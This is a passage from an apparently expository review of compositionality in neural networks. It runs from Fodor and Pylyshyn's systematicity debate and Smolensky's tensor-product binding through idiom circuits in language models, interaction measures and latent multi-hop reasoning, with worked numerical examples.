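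Some connectionists had proposed representing "John loves Mary" as the set of features John-subject, loves and Mary-object. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that "John-subject" is a single feature despite its label. It has no more in common with "John-object" than with "has a handle", so a system that can represent John as the subject may be unable to represent him as the object. Sentences with different meanings can also have the same features, as do "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". A designer could add a feature for each combination, such as John as the lover of Mary, but would then need about as many features as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite an estimate that English has roughly as many twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

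They accept that a neural network could run a Classical system, much as a computer chip runs a program. But then the Classical theory would explain thought, and the network would only implement it. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that the critique wrongly assumed connectionists did without structured representations, when several had tried to build them.

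### Tensor products

The attempt that drew the most argument came from Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. Smolensky divides a structure into roles and the fillers that occupy them. In "dog bites man", "dog" fills the role of subject and "man" fills the role of object. Each filler and each role has its own vector. To bind filler f to role r, the system takes their tensor product f ⊗ r, a grid of numbers whose entry in row i and column j is f_i r_j. It then adds up the bindings:

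structure = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

For a small example, leave out the verb and let dog be (2, 1), man (1, 3), subject (1, 1) and object (1, −1).

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| dog ⊗ subject | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| man ⊗ object | 1, −1 | 3, −3 |
| "dog bites man" (sum) | 3, 1 | 4, −2 |
| "man bites dog" (sum) | 3, −1 | 4, 2 |

The two sentences get different grids, so the system can recover who did the biting. To find the subject of "dog bites man", it multiplies each row by the subject vector, entry by entry, and adds the products. The first row gives 3 + 1 = 4 and the second gives 4 − 2 = 2, and (4, 2) is twice the vector for "dog". Doing the same with the object vector gives (2, 6), which is twice the vector for "man". This method is exact because the two role vectors are at right angles.

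This answers the complaint about "John-subject". The system binds "dog" to the subject role by combining a vector for "dog", which it also uses when "dog" is the object, with a vector for "subject", which it also uses for other nouns. It uses the same operation for every filler and every role.

Yet "dog" and "man" have no interaction. If dog₀ and man₀ are their replacements, the four-run difference is

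(dog ⊗ subject + man ⊗ object) − (dog ⊗ subject + man₀ ⊗ object) − (dog₀ ⊗ subject + man ⊗ object) + (dog₀ ⊗ subject + man₀ ⊗ object) = 0.

Every term cancels, whatever the replacements are. The interaction is between each word and its role. For "dog" and "subject", it is (dog − dog₀) ⊗ (subject − subject₀), where dog₀ and subject₀ are the replacements. If both replacements are zero, the interaction is the whole binding, dog ⊗ subject.

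In practice, a language model has to work out the roles from the text, which might make the words interact. Without "bites", for instance, it is unclear which role "dog" or "man" should have. Removing the verb could therefore change how the model encodes both nouns, even if it uses this method. That interaction would come from identifying the roles, not from joining the nouns' meanings.

Additive encodings have a cost, which Smolensky notes in a different form. The strings "ax", "bx", "ay" and "by" cannot all have linearly independent vectors if the roles are first and second position. The reason is that their four-run difference is zero, so

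ax + by = bx + ay.

A network that added the vectors for "ax" and "by" to store both strings could not tell them apart from "bx" and "ay". This is the problem that Fodor and Pylyshyn raised about John, Mary, Bill and Sally. Smolensky's method can avoid it by using a whole structure as a filler. The system binds the first clause to one role and the second clause to another:

(John ⊗ subject + Mary ⊗ object) ⊗ first clause + (Bill ⊗ subject + Sally ⊗ object) ⊗ second clause.

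With a role for the verb, the grid also records which clause is about loving. The names still don't interact, but the representation grows quickly. If every vector has 10 numbers, a binding has 100, and a binding inside a clause has 1,000.

### Parts that the whole does not contain

The system can recover the vector for "dog", (2, 1), from the grid for "dog bites man", but the vector is not a row or column of that grid, whereas the written sentence contains the word itself. *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (van Gelder, 1989) uses this difference to separate two kinds of compositional representation. A concatenative representation contains its parts, as "P & Q" contains "P". A functional one need not, as long as general and reliable processes can build it from its parts and break it down again.

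Van Gelder's example is Gödel numbering, which turns logical formulas into numbers. If the code for "not" is 3 and the code for P is 5, then the code for "not P" is 2³ × 3⁵ = 1,944. Neither 3 nor 5 appears as a digit in 1,944, but anyone can recover both by factoring it into primes. The example also shows that the amount of interaction reveals little, because it depends on the scale. If a missing symbol has the code 0, the interaction is 1,944 − 8 − 243 + 1 = 1,694 on the ordinary scale and zero on a logarithmic scale, but the rule for building and decoding the number is the same.

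Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, argued that this kind of proposal faces a dilemma. If connectionists can't explain systematicity, they don't have an adequate theory of thought. If they explain it with processes that respond to the constituents of a representation, their networks merely implement a Classical system. Smolensky hoped that tensor products would offer a third option.

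Fodor and McLaughlin objected that the constituents of a tensor product can't cause anything. When a Classical machine writes "dog bites man", the symbol "dog" is on the tape and can affect what the machine does next. A network that represents the sentence as a sum of vectors contains only the sum. The vector for "dog" is one of countless vectors that could be part of such a sum, and because it isn't itself present, it can't have any effects. *Connectionism and the problem of systematicity (continued)* (Fodor, 1997) makes a similar complaint about a later version of the proposal, in which the vectors encode Classical trees that explain compositionality "acausally". He thought this version claimed the explanatory benefits of Classical trees without giving them a causal role.

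Their other objection is that networks don't have to be systematic. A designer can wire a network so that it can represent "a loves b" only if it can also represent "b loves a". But the designer could just as easily make representing "a loves b" depend on representing something unrelated, such as *The Last of the Mohicans*. So systematicity would be the designer's choice, not a consequence of the theory. Hadley pointed out that if this analysis is correct, other connectionist systems would probably do no better than Smolensky's.

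Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, defends Smolensky on both points. The term "connectionist" covers almost any system that isn't Classical and runs in parallel, so the category as a whole doesn't guarantee systematicity. A tensor-product system does, because it applies the same multiplication and addition to every filler. If it can represent "Jack loves Jill", it can represent "Jill loves Jack". A vector can be divided in countless ways, but a sentence can also be divided arbitrarily, as when "Jack loves Jill" is cut into "Ja", "cklovesJ" and "ill". A Classical machine avoids this because it is designed to look for spaces, and a tensor-product network's design likewise specifies its fillers and roles.

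Guarini's reply works for a network that someone has designed. Nobody chose the fillers and roles of a trained language model, so researchers have to discover them. McCoy (2025) presents the hypothesis that trained networks have tensor-product structure without being designed to. Researchers can test this by training a tensor-product representation to approximate the network's vectors. A close fit would support the hypothesis about the vectors, but the objection about causes would remain until someone showed that the network uses the parts.

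That objection seems too strong as a general claim about tensor products, though. Suppose a later layer finds the subject by multiplying the grid by the subject vector, as above, and uses the result to predict "barked". Replacing "dog" with "cat" changes the grid by (cat − dog) ⊗ subject. The later layer now retrieves "cat" as the subject and still retrieves "man" as the object. By ordinary experimental standards, the filler has affected what the network does, even though it has no place of its own in the grid. If no later layer used the subject, the same filler would have no effect. So whether a constituent has a causal effect depends on the rest of the network, and researchers can investigate this by changing one constituent inside a model.

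Some participants thought the dispute about what a representation contains was a distraction. Phillips (1994) argued in *Connectionism and Systematicity* that the difference between concatenative and functional compositionality was not the critical issue, and that standard networks, as researchers then used them, could not demonstrate strong systematicity.

### Composition and interaction in four small systems

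Composition and interaction can occur in any combination.

| | No interaction between the words | Interaction between the words |
|---|---|---|
| Combines the words by a reusable operation | dog ⊗ subject + man ⊗ object | A rule that multiplies "not" by "good" |
| Does not | A function that ignores one word | A lookup table for "not good" |

The tensor-product encoding belongs in the top left cell. A sentiment model that reads only the last word would belong in the bottom left. It gives "not good" and "good" a score of 1, and "not" and an empty text a score of 0, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0. The model doesn't combine anything, although one could say that it applies the same operation, "ignore the first word", to every phrase. A table of memorised scores could also go in this cell if the scores happened to be additive, as those for "good" and "funny" were in an earlier example.

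In the top right cell, the rule multiplies two numbers. The first is −1 if "not" is present and 1 otherwise. The second is the sentiment of the adjective, or 0 if there is no adjective. In the bottom right cell, the model has stored a score for each text and has no rule. "Zippy" is a mildly positive adjective that both systems have learned only on its own.

| Text | Rule | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|
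| empty | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | 1 | 1 |
| "not good" | −1 | −1 |
| "zippy" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "not zippy" | −0.5 | no entry |

For "not" and "good", the interaction is −1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −2 in both systems. More elaborate indices, such as the Shapley-Taylor index and the Fourier coefficients of SPEX, can't distinguish the two systems either, because they use only the model's outputs. Masking more words gives the researcher more outputs, but a larger table could match those as well.

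Integrated Hessians are a partial exception, because the path they follow includes vectors that don't correspond to any word. A rule and a table could give the same output for every text and still differ along that path. But the difference would only show how each system behaves between words, and a table that changed smoothly from one entry to the next could match the rule there too.

The two systems score "not zippy" differently. The rule gives −0.5, but the table has no entry for the phrase. If the table instead adds its scores for the separate words, it returns 0.5, and the interaction is 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.

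Veres cites an argument that neural networks generalise through similarity. If the vectors for "Tuesday" and "Thursday" are close together, they will have similar effects without any rule about days of the week. A table could likewise return the score of the most similar phrase it has stored, which would make the test harder. For "not zippy", that phrase might be "not good", with a score of −1. The sign would be right even though the table has no operation for negation. A test on new phrases therefore needs either adjectives unlike those the model has been given with "not", or predictions about the size of the effect as well as its direction.

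A lookup table is a realistic account of how a language model handles short, common phrases, though not of the whole model, since no model could store every twenty-word sentence. "Not good" and idioms such as "break a leg" appear many times in any large collection of text. These are the kinds of phrases in which researchers have measured interaction, and a model could have stored them while using general rules for everything else.

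### A code that is mixed for one task and direct for another

The parts so far have been words, but a different choice of parts can create or remove an interaction. Smolensky gives two ways to encode the string "ab" using the same method of binding. One binds each letter to its position, giving a ⊗ first + b ⊗ second, so the letters don't interact. The other uses a single binding of "a" to the role "comes before b". If the vector for this role depends on "b" and the replacements are zero, the interaction between the letters is the entire vector.

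Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, tested how such a choice affects a network that has to learn the code. In the experiments they were responding to, two networks develop a code to solve a task together, and researchers look for signs of composition in it. Kharitonov and Baroni instead wrote the codes themselves and trained only the receiving network.

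Each input has two attributes, say colour and shape. The direct code has one symbol for each attribute. The other code has one symbol for their difference and one for their sum, counting in a circle so that the symbols stay within the same range. With five values, 0 to 4, the number after 4 is 0. For colour 1 and shape 3, the difference is 1 − 3 = −2, which wraps around to 3, and the sum is 4, so the message is "3 4".

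| Colour, shape | Direct code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 1 3 | 3 4 |
| 2, 3 | 2 3 | 4 0 |
| 1, 4 | 1 4 | 2 0 |
| 2, 4 | 2 4 | 3 1 |

Changing only the colour changes both symbols of the mixed code. The first symbol alone doesn't narrow down the colour, because a difference of 3 is possible with any of the five colours, but the two symbols together determine both colour and shape. In "3 4", the symbols add up to 7, which becomes 2. This is twice the colour, so the colour is 1. Subtracting the first symbol from the second gives 1, which is twice the shape. The shape is therefore 3, since twice 3 is 6, which becomes 1.

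Kharitonov and Baroni call the mixed code "entangled", meaning that each symbol carries information about both attributes. This is not the same as interaction. In circular arithmetic, each symbol is just a sum or a difference, so the attributes don't interact in producing it. Whether the symbols interact when a network reads them depends on the question. Let the output be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, and replace a removed symbol with 0. For the input with colour 1 and shape 3, the interactions between the two symbols are:

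| Question | Direct code, "1 3" | Mixed code, "3 4" |
|---|---|---|
| Is the colour 1? | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 |
| Is the difference 3? | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0 |

Whether a code is entangled depends on what the reader needs from it. A reader who needs the difference can take it directly from the mixed code, but has to combine parts of the direct code to get it.

The experiments used 31 values for each attribute and held back a fifth of the combinations for testing. The receivers were two kinds of recurrent network, LSTMs and GRUs. The table shows the LSTMs' accuracy on unseen combinations and how many passes through the training data they needed to learn it perfectly.

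| | Task: report the attributes | Task: report the difference and sum |
|---|---|---|
| Direct code | 0.97 (5.3 passes) | 0.06 (20.1 passes) |
| Mixed code | 0.08 (20.1 passes) | 0.97 (5.5 passes) |

The results for the two codes were almost perfectly symmetrical. The network learned quickly and handled new combinations when the code matched the task, but otherwise it learned only the training data and failed on nearly everything new. The GRUs showed the same pattern. On a third task, which required other linear combinations of the attributes, accuracy was zero with both codes. Kharitonov and Baroni suggest that researchers might do better to aim directly for properties such as fast learning and generalisation than to look for compositional codes.

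We could also describe their result as a success for composition with different parts. For the second task, the useful parts are the difference and the sum, and the mixed code has one symbol for each. These parts are useful because a network that had learned them from some messages could read them in new ones. A network couldn't do this if each whole message were a single part, since learning one message wouldn't help it read the next. Without this requirement of reuse, composition would be a matter of description, because an analyst can always find parts that make a code look direct, if necessary by counting each whole message as one part.

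The parts that a network reuses may also be hard for people to see. *Neural Networks Can Understand Compositional Functions That Humans Do Not* (Perkins, 2021) started with a code that has a separate "word" for each attribute and scrambled it in several ways. One method treats the whole message as a long vector, multiplies it by a fixed random matrix, and picks the highest-scoring symbol at each position. Messages scrambled this way scored low on standard measures of compositionality. People who learned some messages in a version of this code that started from abbreviated English words got only 4% of new combinations right. But a two-layer transformer took only 2.2 times as long to learn the scrambled code as the original one.

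Perkins included a hash table, which simply memorises each message separately, so its learning times can be used to check whether the transformer was doing the same. The hash table took about as long to learn a code with a random message for every object as to learn the original code. The transformer took more than 20 times as long on the random code, so it must have been using some structure in the scrambled code that the random code lacked.

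## Telling combination from stored phrases

The four views disagree about two factual questions. The first is whether an interaction between words comes from a general operation that also works on other words or from a stored phrase. The second is whether the model computes an intermediate result and uses it to reach the answer. These questions are separate, because a model could store a phrase and still use its meaning as an intermediate result.

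Researchers usually look for stored phrases among idioms, because no general rule combines the meanings of "kick" and "bucket" to mean "die". A model that understands "He kicked the bucket" must have learned something about that particular combination. If researchers can find the steps the model uses to retrieve the idiom's meaning, they can check whether it uses the same steps for ordinary phrases.

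### Idiom circuits in Gemma 2-2B

Gomes looked for those steps in Gemma 2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, using eight English idioms. For each one, Gomes compared a sentence containing the idiom ("That was a piece of cake") with its figurative meaning ("That was easy") and a version with one word replaced ("That was a slice of cake"). The replacement should have a similar vector to the original word, keep the grammar and barely change the literal meaning, but it must remove the idiomatic meaning. "Booted" can replace "kicked" in "kicked the bucket", but "kicks" can't, because "kicks the bucket" still means dying.

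At each layer, Gomes measured the cosine similarity between the vector at the end of each sentence and the vector at the end of "That was easy". By layer 4, counting from 0, the similarity was about 0.6 for "a piece of cake" and below 0.45 for the altered versions. In later layers, the similarities rose together. A model's vectors tend to point in similar directions, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than the 0.6 alone.

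To find what produces the gap, Gomes ran the model on the idiom but set one connection at a time to its value in the altered sentence. A connection might, for example, carry the vector at "piece" into the key of one attention head. Gomes counted a connection as part of the circuit if the swap changed the similarity to "easy" by more than a threshold, generally between 0.004 and 0.008. Gomes repeated the search with four different replacements per idiom and merged the results.

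Nearly all the important attention between an idiom's words was in layers 0 to 2. The figurative meaning emerged in layers 3 to 5, as the model processed the information it had gathered. Most of this processing happened at the idiom's last word, which avoids unnecessary computation because "piece of" may not be followed by "cake".

A few attention heads recurred across idioms, and Gomes calls them "Idiom Heads". The clearest example is the first head in layer 2. For six of the eight idioms, swapping its values lowered the similarity by 0.09 to 0.20. The swap had no noticeable effect on "a piece of cake", which relied mainly on a head in layer 1. For "rocket science", no head had an effect above 0.03.

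A head used for six idioms might apply one general operation to all of them. Gomes tested this with four idioms of the form "He ___ the ___". The table gives the product of the noun's query and the verb's key in that head. A larger number means the noun attends more to the verb.

| | "kicked" | "hit" | "missed" | "faced" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bucket" | 72 | 50 | 10 | 22 |
| "sack" | 14 | 81 | 25 | 44 |
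| "boat" | 18 | 6 | 70 | 8 |
| "music" | 8 | 40 | 0 | 81 |

The pairs that form idioms score between 70 and 81, while the others average about 20. Each idiom has its own direction in the space of queries and keys, shared by its verb and its noun. "Boat" therefore scores higher with "missed" than with "kicked". The two scores would be about the same if the head simply linked verbs to their objects. The head works rather like a lookup table, in that it compares queries with keys in the same way every time, but the matches are specific to each idiom.

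Early processing also makes the words of an idiom attend to each other more strongly in later layers, which Gomes calls "augmented reception". In "kicked the bucket", for example, replacing "the" with "a" or "this" changed the query that a later head uses at "bucket" to attend to "kicked". So the link between two words can depend on a third, which is another reason to measure interactions among more than two words.

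These results come from one small model and eight idioms, and choosing the thresholds involved some judgement. The search covered only connections between words, so it left out the feedforward layers, which probably do much of the processing that turns the words into a figurative meaning. Gomes traced circuits only for idioms, not for phrases such as "kicked the ball", so we can't tell whether the heads respond to idioms in particular or to any familiar pair of words.

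### Figurative and literal readings side by side

In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025), Oh, Huang and colleagues found idiom heads in Llama 3.2-1B by a different method. They used 245 idioms that also make sense literally, in prompts such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". The next word might be "old" or "sick" if he is dying, and "angry" or "mad" if he is kicking a real bucket. For each idiom, they picked 20 next words that fit the figurative reading and 20 that fit the literal one, then added up the model's probabilities for each set.

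They then replaced one component's output at the idiom's words with that component's average output over all the idiom sentences. Replacing the attention output in layer 1 lowered the figurative total by 0.30 and raised the literal total by 0.16. Replacements after layer 4 had little or no effect. Layer 1 mattered significantly less for paraphrases such as "He would die because he was so", so the replacement was not simply disrupting the model's processing of the sentence in general. The early layers also retrieved the figurative reading in the three other models tested, the largest of which had eight billion parameters. This makes it less likely that Gomes's similar finding is specific to Gemma.

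Next, the team copied the outputs of the early feedforward layers and the 20 strongest idiom heads from the idiom sentence into its literal paraphrase. The figurative total rose by 0.17 on average, but the results varied widely (standard deviation 0.49). Copying from random components had almost no effect. However, 19 of the 20 idiom heads are in layers 0 to 4, while 14 of the 20 random heads are in later layers, where changes at the idiom's words matter little anyway. Random heads from the same early layers would have been a stricter control.

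The model keeps the literal reading of an idiom after retrieving the figurative one. Oh and colleagues found that the figurative reading travels mainly through the word after the idiom, "because", while the literal reading mostly goes directly from the idiom to the final prediction. Both readings remain available even when the context favours one. After "The vending machine ate his coins", disabling an early feedforward layer still lowered the figurative total by 0.33, so the model had retrieved the figurative meaning even though it didn't fit. Attention in layers 3 to 7 then shifted the balance towards the literal reading.

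A high interaction score for an idiom could come from a stored meaning, from ordinary combination of the words, or from competition between the two. The scores that Singhvi and colleagues used mix all three. Separate scores for words like "old" and words like "angry" would at least distinguish the idiomatic reading from the literal one.

### Idioms in translation models

Translation shows more visibly how a model has treated an idiom, because a word-for-word translation usually means that the model missed the figurative meaning. In *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022) studied models that translate English into seven European languages, using about 37,000 sentences containing 1,482 idioms. Some of the idioms were used figuratively ("I felt at sea") and some literally ("the sailors were at sea"). The models translated 76% to 82% of the figurative examples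 word for word. These models are small by current standards, so the rate is weak evidence about today's systems, but it shows that they combined the words by default.

When a model paraphrased a figurative idiom, the idiom's words attended more to each other and less to the rest of the sentence than in literal uses. Attention weights can be a poor guide to what influences a model, so Dankers and colleagues also blocked attention to one word at a time and measured how much the vectors at other words changed. When the idiom was figurative, the vectors at its words changed more than in literal uses if the blocked word was another noun in the idiom, and less if it was a noun outside it. The researchers conclude that the models process figurative idioms more as single units.

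This is good evidence that the extra interaction within idioms is related to meaning. The attention patterns were much the same when the team considered only idioms that occur both literally and figuratively, so neither the words nor the familiarity of the phrase can easily explain them. But a model could still be combining the words in unusual senses, such as "reveal" for "spill" and "secrets" for "beans" in "spill the beans". This would also require the two words to influence each other more than they do in a sentence about cooking.

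The team then tried to turn figurative translations back into literal ones. They trained 50 classifiers, one after another, to predict from the vectors at an idiom's words whether the model would paraphrase it, and removed the information each classifier used. On average, this made 27% to 40% of an idiom's paraphrases literal, depending on the language. For example, the Dutch translation of "we don't see eye to eye" changed from a phrase meaning "we don't agree" to one meaning "we see no eye against eye". Attention within the idiom also fell.

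So when retrieval fails, the model falls back on combining the words. It is less clear what the team removed. Deleting information about the frequency of the idiom's individual words worked nearly as well, changing 27% to 34% of paraphrases. Figurative translations may be fragile enough that many kinds of damage to the vectors would undo them.

### The bottleneck metric

*Recursive Neural Networks with Bottlenecks Diagnose (Non-)Compositionality* (Dankers and Titov, 2023) builds a measure of how far a sentence's meaning departs from step-by-step composition, using the fact that a rule takes less memory than a list of exceptions. The paper uses Tree-LSTMs, which build a vector for a sentence by joining two parts at a time up its parse tree. A Tree-LSTM with long enough vectors can carry individual words up the tree and put off interpreting them. A bottleneck limits how much information each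 step can pass on, so the network has to work out the meaning of each phrase as it goes. The bottleneck can be a penalty on information, random disabling of units, or shorter vectors.

The bottleneck compositionality metric takes two networks, one with a bottleneck and one without, and measures the distance between the vectors they give the same sentence. If each step needs to pass on only the meaning of a phrase, the bottleneck does little harm, so the distance is small.

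Dankers and Titov first tried this on arithmetic, where they could add exceptions. In 12% of the training expressions, a 0 in the right half took the value of the expression's first number. For example, 7 + (2 − 0) normally equals 9, but under the exception the bracket becomes 2 − 7 and the answer is 2. The network can't evaluate that bracket without information about the 7. The bottleneck reduced accuracy much more on such expressions than on normal ones, and the metric ranked them as less compositional.

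The researchers then ranked sentences from film reviews by training the networks to predict sentiment. Sentences that combined positive parts into a positive whole tended to rank as compositional, while those with sarcasm, idioms or a reversal of sentiment tended to rank lower. The low-ranking sentences were also harder for other models. An LSTM scored 50.5% on the most compositional sentences and 39.4% on the least compositional ones, while RoBERTa scored 54.6% and 51.6%. Nobody can check the ranking directly, because there is no agreed list of which reviews are non-compositional. The ranking also depends on the parse trees the researchers supply.

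The metric detects meanings that a network can't work out locally, which is different from detecting stored phrases. The planted exception in the arithmetic task is a general rule, since it applies to any first number. A reversal of sentiment can follow a rule too. Conversely, a network that has memorised "drop dead gorgeous" could pass on "very positive" as soon as it reaches the end of the phrase, and the bottleneck need not interfere. Memorising many such phrases might still have a measurable effect, but a large distance for one sentence could come from either an exception or a rule that needs wider context.

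### Memorised and reasoned interactions

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has tried to sort the interactions themselves. For a set of words S, the group defines

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all T ⊆ S,

where v(T) is the output when only the words in T remain. For two words, this is the four-run difference with every other word removed. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) identifies it with the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory. The group also uses a second type of interaction, which takes effect when at least one of the words is present.

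Lou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs*, compare an interaction to a "phrase" that the model has learned, such as "piece", "of" and "cake" pushing the output towards "easy". To separate memory from reasoning, they divide a prompt into a premise ("Caren works at school as a teacher") and a question ("Emily is the colleague of Caren, Emily works as a"). They measure each interaction among the question's words three times: with the question alone, with the premise added, and averaged over ten prompts that express the same problem in different ways. Then

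- memorised part = interaction with the question alone
- reasoned part = average over the ten prompts − interaction with the question alone
- "chaotic" part = interaction in the original prompt − average over the ten prompts.

The three parts add up to the interaction in the original prompt. The reasoned share was 39% for OPT-1.3B, 43% for LLaMA-7B and 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the chaotic share was 7% to 8% in all three models.

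The method can reveal associations that a model brings to a prompt. In one example, the interaction between "Emily" and "plays" supported the answer "piano". By this definition, 76% of that interaction was memorised. When the team replaced "Emily" with "Joshua Bell", a well-known violinist, the model answered "violin".

But the definition separates information in the premise from everything else the model knows, including its rules. Suppose a model has a general operation for negation and the question contains "not zippy", a phrase it has never seen. The resulting interaction would count as memorised because it doesn't need the premise. The part counted as reasoning could come from copying "teacher" out of the premise, without combining any meanings. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that memory and reasoning have no clear boundary and that a model also memorises its reasoning logic, so they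 limit their claims to reasoning from the context.

The sorting also depends on interactions being stable across prompts that mean the same thing. Averaging over ten prompts helps. But Qin and colleagues found that when a trivial change to a template altered a model's answer, only 3% to 7% of the strongest interactions kept the same sign and a similar size.

Another approach is to sort interactions by whether they generalise. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) trained a second network of the same design on the test data, and counted an interaction in the first network as generalisable if it was also strong in the second. By this measure, over 70% of the effect of single inputs generalised, but only about 33% of the effect of groups of six did. In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic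 Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers and a small BERT model trained on film reviews. When these networks began to overfit, fitting their training data at the expense of new examples, the new interactions mostly involved medium-sized groups of inputs.

The second pattern is partly what chance would produce. Ten inputs form 10 groups of one, 45 pairs and 252 groups of five, but only one group of ten, so noise spread evenly over the groups would peak at groups of five. Cheng and colleagues report the same shape in networks with random weights. This fits their view that overfitting adds something like noise, but memorising a common idiom is different. "Kick the bucket" has three words and means the same in training and test data, so its interaction would count as generalisable even though the model has memorised the phrase.

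Zhang and colleagues stress that the interactions they study belong to the network as a whole, not to particular neurons or circuits. They regard this as an advantage because interactions carry over between models better than neurons do. But it is a drawback for telling rules from stored phrases, because a lookup table can have the same interactions as a rule.

### Shared mechanisms, substitution and frequency

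If a model combines words by a general operation, it should use the same mechanism for pairs of words that have little else in common, including pairs it has never seen. The idiom studies tested part of this prediction and found that different idioms share attention heads, but that in Gemma each idiom needs its own match between query and key. We would expect this if the model stored idioms separately and processed them with shared heads. Measuring ordinary verb-object pairs in the same way would show whether they rely on a common direction, but neither study of idiom heads did this.

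Shared components would not show whether a model combines words or recalls a stored phrase, because storage and general rules can use the same parts. *Reason to Rote* (2025) traced circuits in language models that had memorised noisy training examples while generalising to clean ones. The circuits for generalisation appeared to be subsets of the circuits for memorisation, so the models seem to produce memorised answers by adding to their general mechanism. A model might likewise store "kicked the bucket" using heads that also connect ordinary verbs to their objects.

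Substitution gives a more specific prediction. If "not" works by a rule, replacing "good" with the milder "decent" should make the reversal proportionally smaller, whereas a stored phrase might lose its special meaning as soon as one word changes. Gomes tested substitution only within idioms. Replacing "bucket" with "buckets" or "pail" lowered the average product of its query with the key for "kicked" only from 72 to 66, but replacing "music" with "musical" or "songs" lowered the product with "faced" from 81 to −3. A store of phrases can therefore respond gradually to similar words, as it would if the model retrieved the nearest match. A gradual effect is evidence for a rule only if its size follows the meaning of the new word, and researchers would need matched ordinary phrases to test that.

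If a model has stored a phrase, the phrase's frequency should matter. If the model combines the words by a rule, the words in a rare phrase should interact as much as those in a common one, provided the model knows the words well. Saphra and Lopez came closest to testing this in their "either/or" experiments. They found higher interdependence when they made spans of symbols familiar, but the spans were random strings. In English, the comparison of strong and weak multiword expressions controls for familiarity only roughly. *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity* (2024) estimated idiom frequency from a 52-billion-word web corpus and examined whether it affects how well models recognise idioms, but it tested the models' answers rather than interaction.

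None of these studies compares interaction between words in common and rare phrases with the same ordinary construction, such as "black coffee" and "black yoghurt". Both phrases take their meaning from their words, so if the words in "black coffee" interact more, a stored phrase is the more likely explanation. Researchers would have to match the phrases for the frequency of their individual words and measure logits rather than probabilities, because the softmax alone can create a difference.

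## Whether the model computes and uses intermediate results

A person asked for the birth year of the director of *Cape Fear* will probably think of Martin Scorsese before recalling the year. Questions like this are useful for studying intermediate results because researchers know what to look for inside the model. They would find it much harder to say which intermediate results a model should compute to understand "not good" or "black coffee". But the two-step questions apply two functions in turn to one input, so studies that use them bear only indirectly on how a model combines two words.

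### Knowing both steps

Khandelwal and Pavlick built 18 tasks of the form g(f(x)). Some rely on facts, such as finding a product's maker and then the maker's headquarters. Others use arithmetic, spelling, or finding a word's antonym and translating it. Each prompt gave ten inputs with their final answers, followed by a new input. The prompts didn't name the two functions, because naming them might have led the model to work in two steps.

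The researchers then measured the compositionality gap, which is the share of cases where a model fails at the composition although it can do every step separately. For the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the gap ranged from 20% to 100%, depending on the task. They also compared a wider set of models on four of the tasks:

| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second |
|---|---|---|
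| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart, R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Increasing size helped less as models grew, and Llama 3 did not improve between 70 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned version with 405 billion. Reasoning models generate text before they answer, so they can write down the intermediate result and read it back. Part of the gap may also arise because models have to infer the task. When the prompt included an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster with size.

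Later models do better without writing out intermediate steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of such two-step questions correctly and 34% of three-step ones, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. But the skill seems to need a lot of training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models short sentences stating three people's birth years and which other people were born in the same years, then asked for the birth year of one of those other people. Even with eight billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, no model reliably beat guessing. The largest transformers reached about 50%, against 33.3% for guessing, but adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

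A correct answer may also come from a shortcut. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model could answer "United States" because that country often appears in text about her. Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) went further and trained models on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one. Because no training text linked the question to the answer, these successes are good evidence that a model can sometimes take both steps without writing out the intermediate result.

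### Looking inside for the first step

To find out which route a model takes, Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the last. This ranks all the tokens in the vocabulary. The intermediate result scores 1 if it ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on. They took its best score at any layer as a sign of how strongly the model represented it. They looked only at cases where the model could do each step separately.

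The three-billion-parameter Llama 3 showed a clear intermediate result when translating a word's antonym into Spanish. Given "bogus", for instance, it represented "authentic" before "auténtico". But when it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director was not detectable at any layer, even when the year was correct. Adding 10 to a number and doubling it also left different traces from adding 100 and doubling it, even though the tasks have the same form. Across all the tasks, 82% of examples scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the model usually seemed either to compute the intermediate result or to bypass it.

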